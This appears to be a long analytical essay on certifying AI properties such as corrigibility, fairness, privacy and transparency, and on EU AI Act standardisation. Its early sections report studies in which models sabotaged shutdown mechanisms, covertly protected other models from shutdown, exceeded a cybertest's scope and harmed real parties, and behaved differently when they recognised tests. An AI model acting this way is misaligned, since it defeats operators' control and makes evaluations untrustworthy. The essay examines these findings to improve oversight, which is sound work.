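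In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how serious the problem is for more capable agents. He says the usual arguments that these agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would be catastrophic need further assumptions about what the agents value. An agent that cares about human preferences could treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would do harm.

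He also warns of a "safety tax", meaning performance lost for the sake of safety. One method trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. In a simple game, an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained this way chooses at random between the short and long games, so it collects fewer coins on average, and the loss grows if the long game offers more. This is a good objection to that method, but a certification scheme could require corrigible behaviour without prescribing how to achieve it. A company also has ordinary reasons to want this behaviour, such as being able to stop a botched database move.

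#### Who gets to correct the system

A corrigible system is useful to whoever controls it, including a government planning to cancel elections. Corrigibility can also conflict with good values, since a corrigible agent would have to accept shutdown even when resisting could prevent a disaster. Carey and Everitt accept that users may make harmful requests, and say designers must then limit users' control.

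Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) includes "hard constraints", things that the developer's Claude models should never do, whatever the argument for doing them. These mean that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, even to prevent someone else from carrying out a much more dangerous attack with biological weapons. Anthropic accepts this consequence for the sake of predictability. But Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It can always satisfy both rules because refusing to act never breaks a hard constraint.

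This answers part of the objection about control, because a would-be dictator could switch Claude off but should not be able to make it help. Retraining is harder to deal with, because the dictator could train Claude to cooperate if it accepted every correction, but resisting corrections it judged unethical would make it less corrigible. *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics*, a commentary on the constitution, suggests that teaching Claude to refuse some corrections may make it less obedient in general, and describes this as a slight increase in one risk in exchange for less misuse.

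A participant in the online discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that several acquaintances would rather train models simply to follow orders. They worry that a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good.

A certifier can require the provider to specify who counts as a legitimate operator and for which actions, even though it cannot settle this dispute. The certificate for the database agent might state that the manager and the security team may stop it and that only the provider may retrain it. It might also state whose instruction prevails if they disagree.

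### Can testing establish a disposition?

An assessor can observe how a system behaves in tests but has to infer how it would behave elsewhere. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. The models worked on simple problems and learned partway through that a shutdown was coming. Some interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish.

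The wording of the instructions made a large difference. According to Thorstad's account of the study, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over all others. Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Some models resisted in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

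Thorstad cautions against drawing broad conclusions from one kind of task with no serious harm at stake. He also cites a Google DeepMind team that eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how the shutdown worked. This suggests that the resistance came from unclear instructions rather than self-preservation. A certifier still has to consider unclear instructions, because real operators write them too. The tests should therefore include the wording that operators use, and the certificate should state it.

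Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes Google DeepMind research that traced earlier cases of blackmail and covert resistance largely to prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal. But it also reports a study led by the computer scientist Dawn Song in which models acted covertly to protect other models from shutdown, although the prompt never mentioned protecting them. A test that only checks whether an agent accepts its own shutdown would not detect this behavior.

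Assessors also need to know how far a result from one setting applies to others. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) studies when an agent that does not resist shutdown in one setting will also not resist in a new one. Its definition allows an agent to resist for a while as long as it eventually shuts down. This standard would be too weak for the database agent, which could do all its damage before it shuts down.

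#### When a model says it is being tested

Corrigibility is also difficult to test because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model failed to respect the limits of a task rather than to accept shutdown, but these failures matter for any test of a disposition.

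*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

AISI (2026) found in October that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks. A drop caused by training should continue in ordinary use, but one caused by awareness of being tested may not.

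Suppose an agent accepts shutdown in all of 600 test runs. The 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of resistance, by the rule given earlier for runs without failures, is 3/600, or 0.5 per cent. But if the agent recognised 540 of the runs as tests, only 60 show how it behaves when it takes a request to be real. The bound for such requests is then 3/60, or 5 per cent. Even this assumes the assessor can identify those 60 runs, but the agent may recognise a test without saying so.

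Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5 illustrates the risk of dismissing such behaviour, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can do real harm.

For these reasons, a certifier could not honestly state that an agent is corrigible without qualification. A certificate could report how often the agent accepted correction, in which scenarios and under what wording, and how often it said it was being tested. The company could add records of shutdowns outside testing, although most would be routine and give the agent little reason to resist. The certifier could also require an off switch that the agent cannot reach. Soares and colleagues would not call an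 agent corrigible if only such a switch restrained it, but the certifier could truthfully call it controllable.

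## How the properties overlap and conflict

Controllability and corrigibility are closely related but need separate tests. People use the word "overlap" for four different relations between such properties, and an assessor has to treat each differently.

### Four kinds of overlap

One property can be part of another. In Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, robustness is one of five risk areas within reliability. A scheme that also listed robustness separately would count a robustness fault twice.

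One property can be a means to another. Access controls are a security measure, but they also keep unauthorized people away from personal data, so assessors who follow the catalogue must consider how far security measures reduce data protection risks. Security does not guarantee data protection, though, since a hospital can keep its records secure and still use them unlawfully.

One test can provide evidence about two properties. Suppose an assessor changes "male" to "female" in a loan application and runs it again. If the decision changes, this is evidence of unfairness. If the explanation of the original decision also did not indicate that sex mattered, the change is evidence of poor transparency too. The assessor must still judge the two properties separately, because a system may discriminate and still explain its decisions accurately.

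EU law now similarly lets one assessment count under two laws. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, automatically meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This saves work, but a mistake in the assessment then affects compliance with both laws.

Finally, two properties can have only a name in common, as with the autonomy of a person and the autonomy of a machine. An assessor should give them different names, because evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

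### Three causes of conflict

Properties conflict when improving one makes another worse. In credit scoring, for example, more information about applicants usually makes predictions more accurate, but data protection law requires lenders to collect no more than they need.

A conflict between two requirements is logical if no system could meet both, as with some pairs of fairness measures when base rates differ between groups. It is technical if no known method meets both but a better one might. If a known method meets both but someone has to pay for it, the conflict is about cost. Better technology cannot remove a logical conflict, so the certification scheme has to relax one of the requirements. If cost is the only obstacle, the certifier can insist on both.

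### Fairness tests need sensitive data

Most fairness measures require knowing each person's group, such as their ethnicity. Companies often lack this information, and in the US the law generally bars lenders from collecting it except for mortgages. Assessors there often guess people's race from their names and addresses.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) measured how guessing people's race affects a fairness test. They took voter records for about 1.85 million people in North Carolina, which included each person's stated race, and matched them with average car insurance premiums by postcode, age and sex. They then calculated how much more black drivers would pay than white drivers, first using the stated race and then the guessed one.

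| Black–white gap in monthly premium | Stated race | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Adjusted for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

The guesses exaggerated the gap by about 30 per cent in both cases, the net result of two opposing effects. About 22 per cent of the people the method labelled black had described themselves as white, and about 11 per cent of those it labelled white had described themselves as black. Mixing the groups makes their averages more alike, which alone would have reduced the unadjusted gap to $1.71. But the method and the premiums both depend partly on where people live, so the mistakes were correlated with price, and this widened the gap by more than the mixing narrowed it.

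If a regulator allowed a gap of $3, the same insurer would pass with the stated data and fail with the guesses. For Asian and Hispanic drivers, the adjusted gaps were almost the same with either method, but an assessor without the stated data could not have known this. The premiums were averages for a standard driver, so the figures do not show what any company charged real customers.

*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) shows that an assessor can estimate fairness, or at least the range it falls in, when the sensitive information is in a separate dataset. Suppose a bank accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants from one district, and a census shows that 90 per cent of residents belong to group *a*. If the applicants resemble the residents, the bank accepted between 400 and 500 of the 900 applicants in group *a*, or 44 to 56 per cent. But for the 100 applicants in group *b*, the rate could be anything from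 0 to 100 per cent. The method is therefore least precise for small minorities, whom fairness tests are often meant to protect.

A provider can mostly resolve this conflict by spending money. It can ask volunteers for the information, store it securely and delete it afterwards, as long as the law permits this.

#### The AI Act's rule on sensitive data

In the EU, the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that deploy these systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the bias could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not require the newly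 covered companies to look for bias.

The company may use the data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must restrict re-use and access, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, and record why it needed them. It may not let other parties see them, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

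Two of these conditions complicate certification. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could stop an outside assessor from examining the data. The assessor might then have to write the test, have the provider run it, and see only the totals. Because the provider must also delete the data, it may have to collect them again before the next assessment.

The requirement to consider synthetic data first may be less of a barrier to using real data than it appears. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that when the software modelled each group separately under strong privacy protection, the synthetic data were less useful and put the smaller group at a disadvantage. A provider could cite such a result to argue that it needs real data. But the effect depended on the method, and privacy protection made no visible difference to one simple model.

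In the recitals, the European Union justifies the wider permission by calling the correction of bias a "substantial public interest". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the reform weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position on the original proposal in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, they wanted to keep the test of strict necessity for such processing, clearly limit its scope and require robust safeguards. The final text keeps that test, but its scope is broad.

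### Disclosure can help attackers

Information that helps users understand a system can also help someone copy or deceive it. The Fraunhofer catalogue discusses this risk only in general terms, but a calculation shows how large it can be in a simple case.

Suppose a lender's formula multiplies 20 facts about an applicant by 20 secret weights, adds a secret constant and accepts everyone whose score is above zero. If the website displays the exact score, an attacker can submit 21 suitably chosen applications and solve 21 equations for the 21 unknown numbers. If it displays only "yes" or "no", each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the attacker needs at least 200 applications to learn the relative sizes of the numbers to ten binary digits each, or about one part in 1,000. Hiding the score means the attack takes more than nine times as many applications, but does not prevent it.

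The catalogue therefore requires providers to show that an application displays only the results its users need. An image classifier, for example, can usually name the most likely category without listing the probability of every other one. Providers must also address any conflict with their duty to inform people.

Much of the conflict between transparency and security disappears if different people get different information. An inspector bound to secrecy can see a system's whole formula without helping an attacker. But the two requirements can be logically incompatible when the person entitled to an explanation may also be the attacker. If a bank tells customers that its fraud filter blocked a payment because it exceeded 500 euros, any thieves among them also learn to stay within that limit.

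### Privacy noise can harm small groups

Differential privacy hides individuals by adding noise, and the same amount of noise causes a larger percentage error in a small group. Suppose a hospital publishes patient counts with an ε of 0.1. The usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 patients here. That is an error of 0.1 per cent for a group of 10,000, but 20 per cent for a group of 50.

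Training a neural network privately can also disadvantage small groups. Each record changes the model's settings, and private training limits the size of each change before adding noise. Records from small groups would often produce larger changes because the model fits them poorly, so the limit removes more of what the model could have learned from them. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) attributes unequal losses between groups to this limit, the imbalance in group sizes, and differences in how strongly the data express each group's features.

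In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without privacy protection on six datasets, for tasks such as predicting income or exam results. They set the privacy parameter ε to 5. With protection, overall accuracy fell on all six datasets, and the accuracy gap between two groups widened on four. In one of those four, the groups were images of the digits 2 and 8, so that result shows how the method behaves but involves no discrimination against people.

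The researchers then tuned the private models' settings, such as the learning rate, instead of copying them from the ordinary models. This narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets and, on one of them, removed all of the gap that privacy had added. But tuning reveals more information about the data, so the true privacy guarantee is weaker than the stated one. The effect of privacy also depended on the measure used. When the models predicted employment, privacy widened the gap in error rates but not the gap in accuracy.

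These results suggest that much of the conflict is technical. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) supports this, because setting a minimum value for the cap improved accuracy for the worst-served classes. Part of the conflict is also about cost, since a developer can often reduce the relative noise by collecting more records from the small group.

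Fairness and privacy also conflict logically, but only in a narrow case. According to *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026), Cummings and colleagues proved in 2019 that exact fairness and differential privacy cannot coexist with nontrivial accuracy. The likely reason is that, under strict differential privacy, any model a procedure could produce from one dataset must also be a possible result from every other dataset. To guarantee exact fairness, each of these models would have to be exactly fair on all possible data, which is true only of trivial models, such as one that gives everyone the same answer. The proof does not cover approximate fairness, so a certifier can avoid the logical conflict by allowing a small departure from exact fairness.

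### Whether accurate models have to be opaque

Cremers and colleagues describe the tension between accuracy and explicability as a long-known dilemma. They say that "black box" models, whose inner workings people cannot follow, are often more accurate and robust than rule-based models. Some people go further and hold that accuracy requires opacity.

This view has a mathematical basis. Simple models are a subset of all models, so the best simple model can match, but not beat, the best model of any kind on the training data. A certifier also cares about new data, on which a complex model may do worse because it has learned patterns peculiar to its training data. The classifier that recognised horses by a watermark would look accurate until it was tested on horses without the watermark.

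The size of the loss therefore depends on the task. A simple model is unlikely to do well on photographs, since a single pixel means little by itself, but it may do well on a loan file with 20 meaningful entries. The conflict is therefore technical at most, and some tasks may not involve it at all. If a provider claims to need an opaque model, a certifier could ask it to build the best simple model it can and report the difference in performance on new data. The Fraunhofer catalogue accepts that in credit scoring, after careful consideration, it may be reasonable to give up some performance for an interpretable model.

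### How overlap changes the verdict

Suppose a certifier scores two systems out of ten. System A gets 9 for transparency and 4 for security, while system B gets 5 and 9. B has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. Splitting transparency into "documentation" and "explanations", and giving each system its old transparency score for both, raises A's average to 7.33 and lowers B's to 6.33. A now ranks higher, although neither system has changed.

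Splitting the entry raised the weight of transparency from one-half to two-thirds. If transparency has weight *w*, A scores 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) and B scores 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*), so A scores higher when *w* is above 5/9. Anyone who divides a property into parts and averages the results is choosing weights, even if unintentionally.

A certifier could instead judge each system by its weakest score. B then wins by 5 to 4, before and after the split. But this rule assumes that a 4 for security is as bad as a 4 for transparency. If the transparency assessors marked two points more strictly, A would get 7 for transparency and 4 for security, B would get 3 and 9, and A would win by 4 to 3. Both averages would fall by one point, so B would still have the higher average. Splitting a property can also lower a system's weakest score. If B's 5 for transparency combined an 8 for documentation and a 2 for explanations,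 splitting it would lower B's weakest score to 2.

Existing frameworks for assessing AI risk have not settled on a rule. Many say only that someone should combine the results at the end. The few that supply a formula use one of three:

- The assurance framework by Leslie and colleagues and the "criticality pyramid" of Germany's Data Ethics Commission take the highest risk level, which amounts to judging by the weakest score.
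- The VCIO model, which breaks values down into criteria, indicators and observable facts, averages scores.
- Another approach adds up some sets of points and subtracts others.

None of these formulas adjusts its weights to what the system is used for, although security may matter far more in a power station than in a film recommender. Many of the scores also begin as verbal judgements, such as one point for "little to no impact" and two for "moderate". Averaging them assumes that the step from one to two is as large as the step from two to three, but nobody has measured whether it is.

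*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) accepts that weights will vary but says providers should declare and justify them in a standard format. Readers could then recalculate the result with other weights and see that the choice between A and B depends on the weighting.

#### Fraunhofer's alternative to a formula

The Fraunhofer catalogue avoids adding up scores. For each of its six dimensions, the assessor first decides whether the need for protection is low, medium or high. Where the need is medium or high, the assessor then classes the remaining risk as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. The overall verdict follows from these classes:

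- If any such dimension has an unacceptable risk, the system fails.
- If the risk is negligible in every such dimension, the system passes.
- In the remaining cases, the system can pass only if the remaining risks are hard to avoid because of conflicts between dimensions, and the provider has justified its priorities.

A system with an unacceptable security risk fails, however transparent it is. A system with a non-negligible weakness in transparency can pass only if fixing the weakness would cause harm elsewhere, for example by helping attackers. A system that merely lacks logs its provider could add without such harm should not pass.

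This procedure does not require a point of security to equal a point of transparency, and it distinguishes real conflicts from neglect. However, it gives providers a reason to blame every weakness on a conflict. Assessors also have to decide what is "unacceptable" and which justifications are "plausible", and they may disagree. Under the catalogue, an authority within the organisation should confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks, which makes the decision traceable but not independent.

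### Proportionality as a way to settle conflicts

Cremers and colleagues propose to settle conflicts between audit areas using the legal principle of proportionality. Under this principle, as German and EU lawyers commonly apply it, a measure that restricts someone's rights must have a legitimate aim, help achieve it, restrict those rights no more than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit.

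A lender may want to record applicants' ethnic origin to test for discrimination. The aim is legitimate, and the North Carolina results suggest that the test is more accurate with stated race than with guessed race. To decide whether the recording is necessary, the assessor asks whether data from volunteers or a separate dataset would work as well. Article 4a sets much the same requirement, since it allows sensitive data only if other data would not be enough. Finally, the assessor weighs the applicants' interest in privacy against their interest in equal treatment.

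The most useful question for a certifier is whether weakening one property is necessary to achieve another, because evidence can often answer it. If a different training method gives the same privacy guarantee with a smaller accuracy gap, a provider has no good reason to use the worse one. Asking this question would also expose many conflicts that providers could resolve by spending more money.

Evidence alone cannot settle how much weight each property should get when they conflict. Suppose a stronger privacy guarantee protects 10,000 patients a little better but causes the system to miss three more illnesses in a minority group of 200 patients. Two careful assessors could agree on every number and still reach opposite verdicts. Courts face the same difficulty, but they publish their reasons, follow earlier decisions and allow appeals. Certifiers could likewise publish how they resolved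 each conflict and explain any departure from an earlier case.

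## Why disciplines and institutions disagree about the list

Assessors may weigh the same numbers differently partly because of their training. Computer scientists tend to want a property they can measure, lawyers a judgement they can defend in the individual case, and philosophers a justification for requiring the property at all. Cremers and colleagues, whose team included all three disciplines, compared these approaches in their 2019 white paper.

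### What each discipline wants from a property

Some US courts, for example, make probation decisions with the help of software that forecasts whether an offender will commit another crime. A computer scientist would test this software on cases that were not used to train it and report how often its forecasts were right. Engineers expect a trained model to make some wrong forecasts and want to know how many.

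A lawyer has to consider the one man whom the court refused probation. Software that is right about 80 per cent of offenders may still be wrong about him, and he may be entitled to reasons that he can challenge. Cremers and colleagues also cite the German constitution, under which the state may not degrade people to mere objects of its actions. A lawyer might therefore prefer a forecast that a judge can examine to a more accurate one that nobody can explain.

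A philosopher may ask why anyone should stay in prison because of what similar people did after their release, and better accuracy would not answer that question. Cremers and colleagues expect philosophers to work out what terms such as fairness and autonomy mean for AI, and to justify applying principles such as human rights to everyone. They also deny that ethics can be written as code that answers yes or no to every question, because moral views change and people do not easily agree on one moral system.

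This makes certification difficult, since a certifier must eventually say yes or no. The white paper's team wanted inspectors to work from a catalogue of requirements, but left conflicting values to be weighed case by case. An inspector can therefore look up how to measure an error rate, but not whether that rate justifies refusing someone probation.

### What "risk" means to an engineer, a manager and a rights lawyer

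Disciplines that use the same word may not notice that they disagree. Suppose a city wants software that stops suspicious benefit payments until an official has checked them. Version A would wrongly stop 1,000 payments a year, spread evenly among claimants. Version B would wrongly stop only 300, but almost all to people from one ethnic minority. Each mistake would delay a payment by two weeks.

A safety engineer assesses risk by combining how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Version A causes 2,000 weeks of delay a year and version B causes 600, so B carries less risk.

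The city's risk manager may follow ISO's management standards, which define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's and might include recovering money and avoiding bad publicity. The effect can be good or bad, so even an unexpectedly large saving would count as a risk. The manager might choose either version, and would list a possible discrimination case over B as one cost among several.

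A fundamental rights lawyer would probably object to B. The city would have to justify treating the minority differently, and the fact that 700 other people now receive their money on time would not be enough. The lawyer might object even if officials released every payment the same day and nobody lost anything.

The AI Act uses the engineer's formula but applies it to fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A provider must therefore judge how severe an act of discrimination is, and there is no agreed unit for that. One provider might rate the minority's delayed payments as a minor inconvenience and another as a serious violation.

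The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard for AI, could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It decided that the standard was unsuitable because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their overall objectives and concepts of risk. A company therefore cannot rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to meet this requirement.

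The European standards committee had also refused to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Bisconti and Galisai prefer to reuse international text where possible, because conflicting standards cause trouble for companies that sell worldwide. But they accept that Europe needs its own wording where its law imposes duties with no international counterpart.

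### How much ethics guidelines agree

Surveys of ethics guidelines seem to show much more agreement. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) examined 84 documents, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent ones, and *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200.

| Share of documents mentioning the theme | Jobin and colleagues (84) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Corrêa and colleagues (200) |
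|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 83% |
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 100% | 76% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 69% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% | 67% |

The columns differ partly because the researchers chose different documents and grouped words differently. Jobin and colleagues, for example, counted equality, inclusion, access and redress under "justice and fairness". Broad categories like this make agreement look greater than it is, because a guideline on wheelchair access and one on the right of appeal would both have counted, even if neither covered the other's subject.

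No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Jobin and colleagues also found that guidelines using the same principle differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were poorly represented, so the figures do not measure global agreement.

A researcher could test whether two organisations agree on meaning by giving both the same systems to assess and comparing their verdicts. Counting words cannot replace this test, because two organisations that both endorse fairness might still disagree about the city's two versions if one counts mistakes and the other looks at who suffers them.

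In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt warns that agreement on broad principles may hide deep political and moral disagreement. He compares AI with medicine, which also relies on a few general principles. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and they have a long professional history, established ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing boards that hold them to account. When they are unsure what "do no harm" requires, they can consult precedents and colleagues. AI developers have much less of this, and a developer told to "be fair" may find little guidance beyond another list of principles.

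Certification could supply some of what Mittelstadt finds missing, such as tested methods and penalties for ignoring them. But it cannot give everyone the same aim. Even when a system is certified, a lender still wants to make a profit and an applicant still wants a loan.

### Whether a certificate can inform people who disagree

These disagreements suggest an argument against certifying such properties at all:

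1. A certificate informs its readers only if they share the meaning of the property it names.
2. Fairness, transparency and the other properties on the lists are essentially contested concepts.
3. People who use an essentially contested concept do not share its meaning.
4. Therefore, no certificate of these properties can inform its readers.

A certificate can inform readers who disagree about what a property means, as long as it states what the assessor checked. Readers may need to share a meaning if the certificate consists of one word. If a hiring tool's label says only "fair", an applicant may take this to mean that men and women have equal chances, while an employer takes it to mean that the best candidates are hired. Shoppers disagree about whether free-range hens live well, but the label on the eggs is still informative because the law specifies that the hens must have access to the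 open air. Similarly, if a certificate reports only error rates, someone who thinks fairness requires equal selection rates still learns that the tool passed a test, though one she considers insufficient.

Many people will read only the word, which weakens this reply. A certifier can reduce the problem by printing the criterion on the label instead of in a report that few people open.

Not all of these properties are essentially contested. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), with art and democracy among his examples. People use such a concept to praise a complex achievement, but they disagree about which parts of it matter most. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word and has real arguments for that use. Gallie also required that the rivals trace their use back to a shared exemplar, and that their competition plausibly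 help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Fairness meets most of these conditions, although it is hard to say what its shared exemplar would be. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes a dispute over job advertisements on Facebook. In France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93 per cent of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6 per cent of the time, although they did not target either sex. The French equalities regulator found this discriminatory. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. More accurate measurement would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether people's existing interests are a fair basis for deciding which jobs they see.

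Reliability is different because once engineers have specified what a claim of reliability covers, they have little left to dispute except how reliable the system must be. Autonomy is often merely ambiguous, and using separate names for a person's autonomy and a machine's removes much of the confusion. Safety lies in between, since people can agree on how to estimate a risk and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

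People who disagree about a contested concept such as fairness can often still agree on what counts as a clear failure. Those who disagree about the city's software, for example, might all call it unfair if it stopped all payments to one ethnic group and to no other. A certificate may therefore be most informative when it lists specific failures that the assessor looked for and did not find.

#### Agreeing on a test for different reasons

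People may also agree on a test without agreeing on why it is a good one. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on the outcome of a case but disagree about the theory behind it, or never discuss it. He also described the reverse, agreement on an abstract principle but not on what it requires. The surveys of guidelines mostly found this second kind of agreement, whereas a certifier needs people to agree on particular tests.

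Suppose a certifier proposes to test voice-control software with speakers of ten regional accents and fail it if the error rate for any accent exceeds a set limit. A lawyer might support this test because of the principle of equal treatment, an engineer because uneven error rates point to gaps in the training data, and a sales manager because customers return products that fail to recognize their speech. The certifier can use the test without deciding whose reason is best.

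But the agreement may break down when a new case arises. If somebody proposes adding people with speech impairments, the lawyer's reason supports the change, but the sales manager may think the group is too small to justify the cost. The agreement also reflects only the views of the people who took part. If nobody asked speakers with strong accents, the limit might satisfy all of the participants and still be too lenient, so it matters a great deal who sits on the committees that write the tests.

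### How the European standards committee works

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) does much of this work for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. National standards bodies appoint the experts, who draft the texts in working groups. In these texts, as Bisconti and Galisai explain, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An annex matches the requirements to provisions of the law. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and normally to a formal vote.

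In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described who takes part in the standards work. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. Environmental groups have a representative who follows the work but seems less active. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They may advise on the law but do not draft or vote.

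Industry's influence is hard to measure. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them. In a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. In its reply, the Commission did not say how many people answered, or whether an independent expert might also advise technology companies. A head count would not settle the question anyway, since a company can pay someone to attend every meeting, while a charity's expert may have to cover several committees.

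#### Missed deadlines and the state of the drafts

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and structure, and how they fitted together. Bisconti and Galisai's account suggests that a deeper cause is the need to standardise methods that researchers are still developing.

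In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up their work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a new drafting group would help to complete the texts. If the public enquiry on a draft had a positive outcome, the organisations could skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next edition. A patients' group that found a serious gap during the enquiry might therefore have to wait until the second edition for a fix, while providers could use the first to claim a presumption of conformity if the Commission cited it.

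The table lists the main standards and drafts. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards institute, gives their numbers and titles.

| Number | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft finalised in December 2025 and sent to the Commission before public enquiry; still in development in October 2026 |
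| prEN 18283 | Bias | Opened for public comment in October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development in October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In development in October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development in October 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development in October 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in October 2026 |

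The one finished standard concerns how a provider organises its work, not the qualities of the system itself.

### Who should make the value choices

Critics object that private organisations are making decisions that belong to legislatures. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says the EU should not use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot see its minutes or its members' affiliations. When the Ombudsman opened her inquiry in September 2025, she noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

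The draft on bias illustrates such a choice. According to Napolitano, it acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise every fairness measure at once. Providers must identify the groups at risk, starting with those protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They must then choose and justify a measure for each risk and set their tolerances before testing. The draft requires them to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends that they test real-world outcomes.

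The committee has therefore let the companies that sell the systems choose a definition of fairness, provided they give reasons. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers increasingly set the standards for their own systems, and the committee's decision fits this trend. Napolitano adds that the reasons go into technical documents that authorities can see but job applicants cannot. Most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so often no outsider will examine their choice of definition before the system goes on sale.

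This approach may also conflict with the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, which says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Two providers of similar hiring tools could choose different measures, both follow the standard, and reject different applicants, even though a choice that a provider explains is not arbitrary in the ordinary sense.

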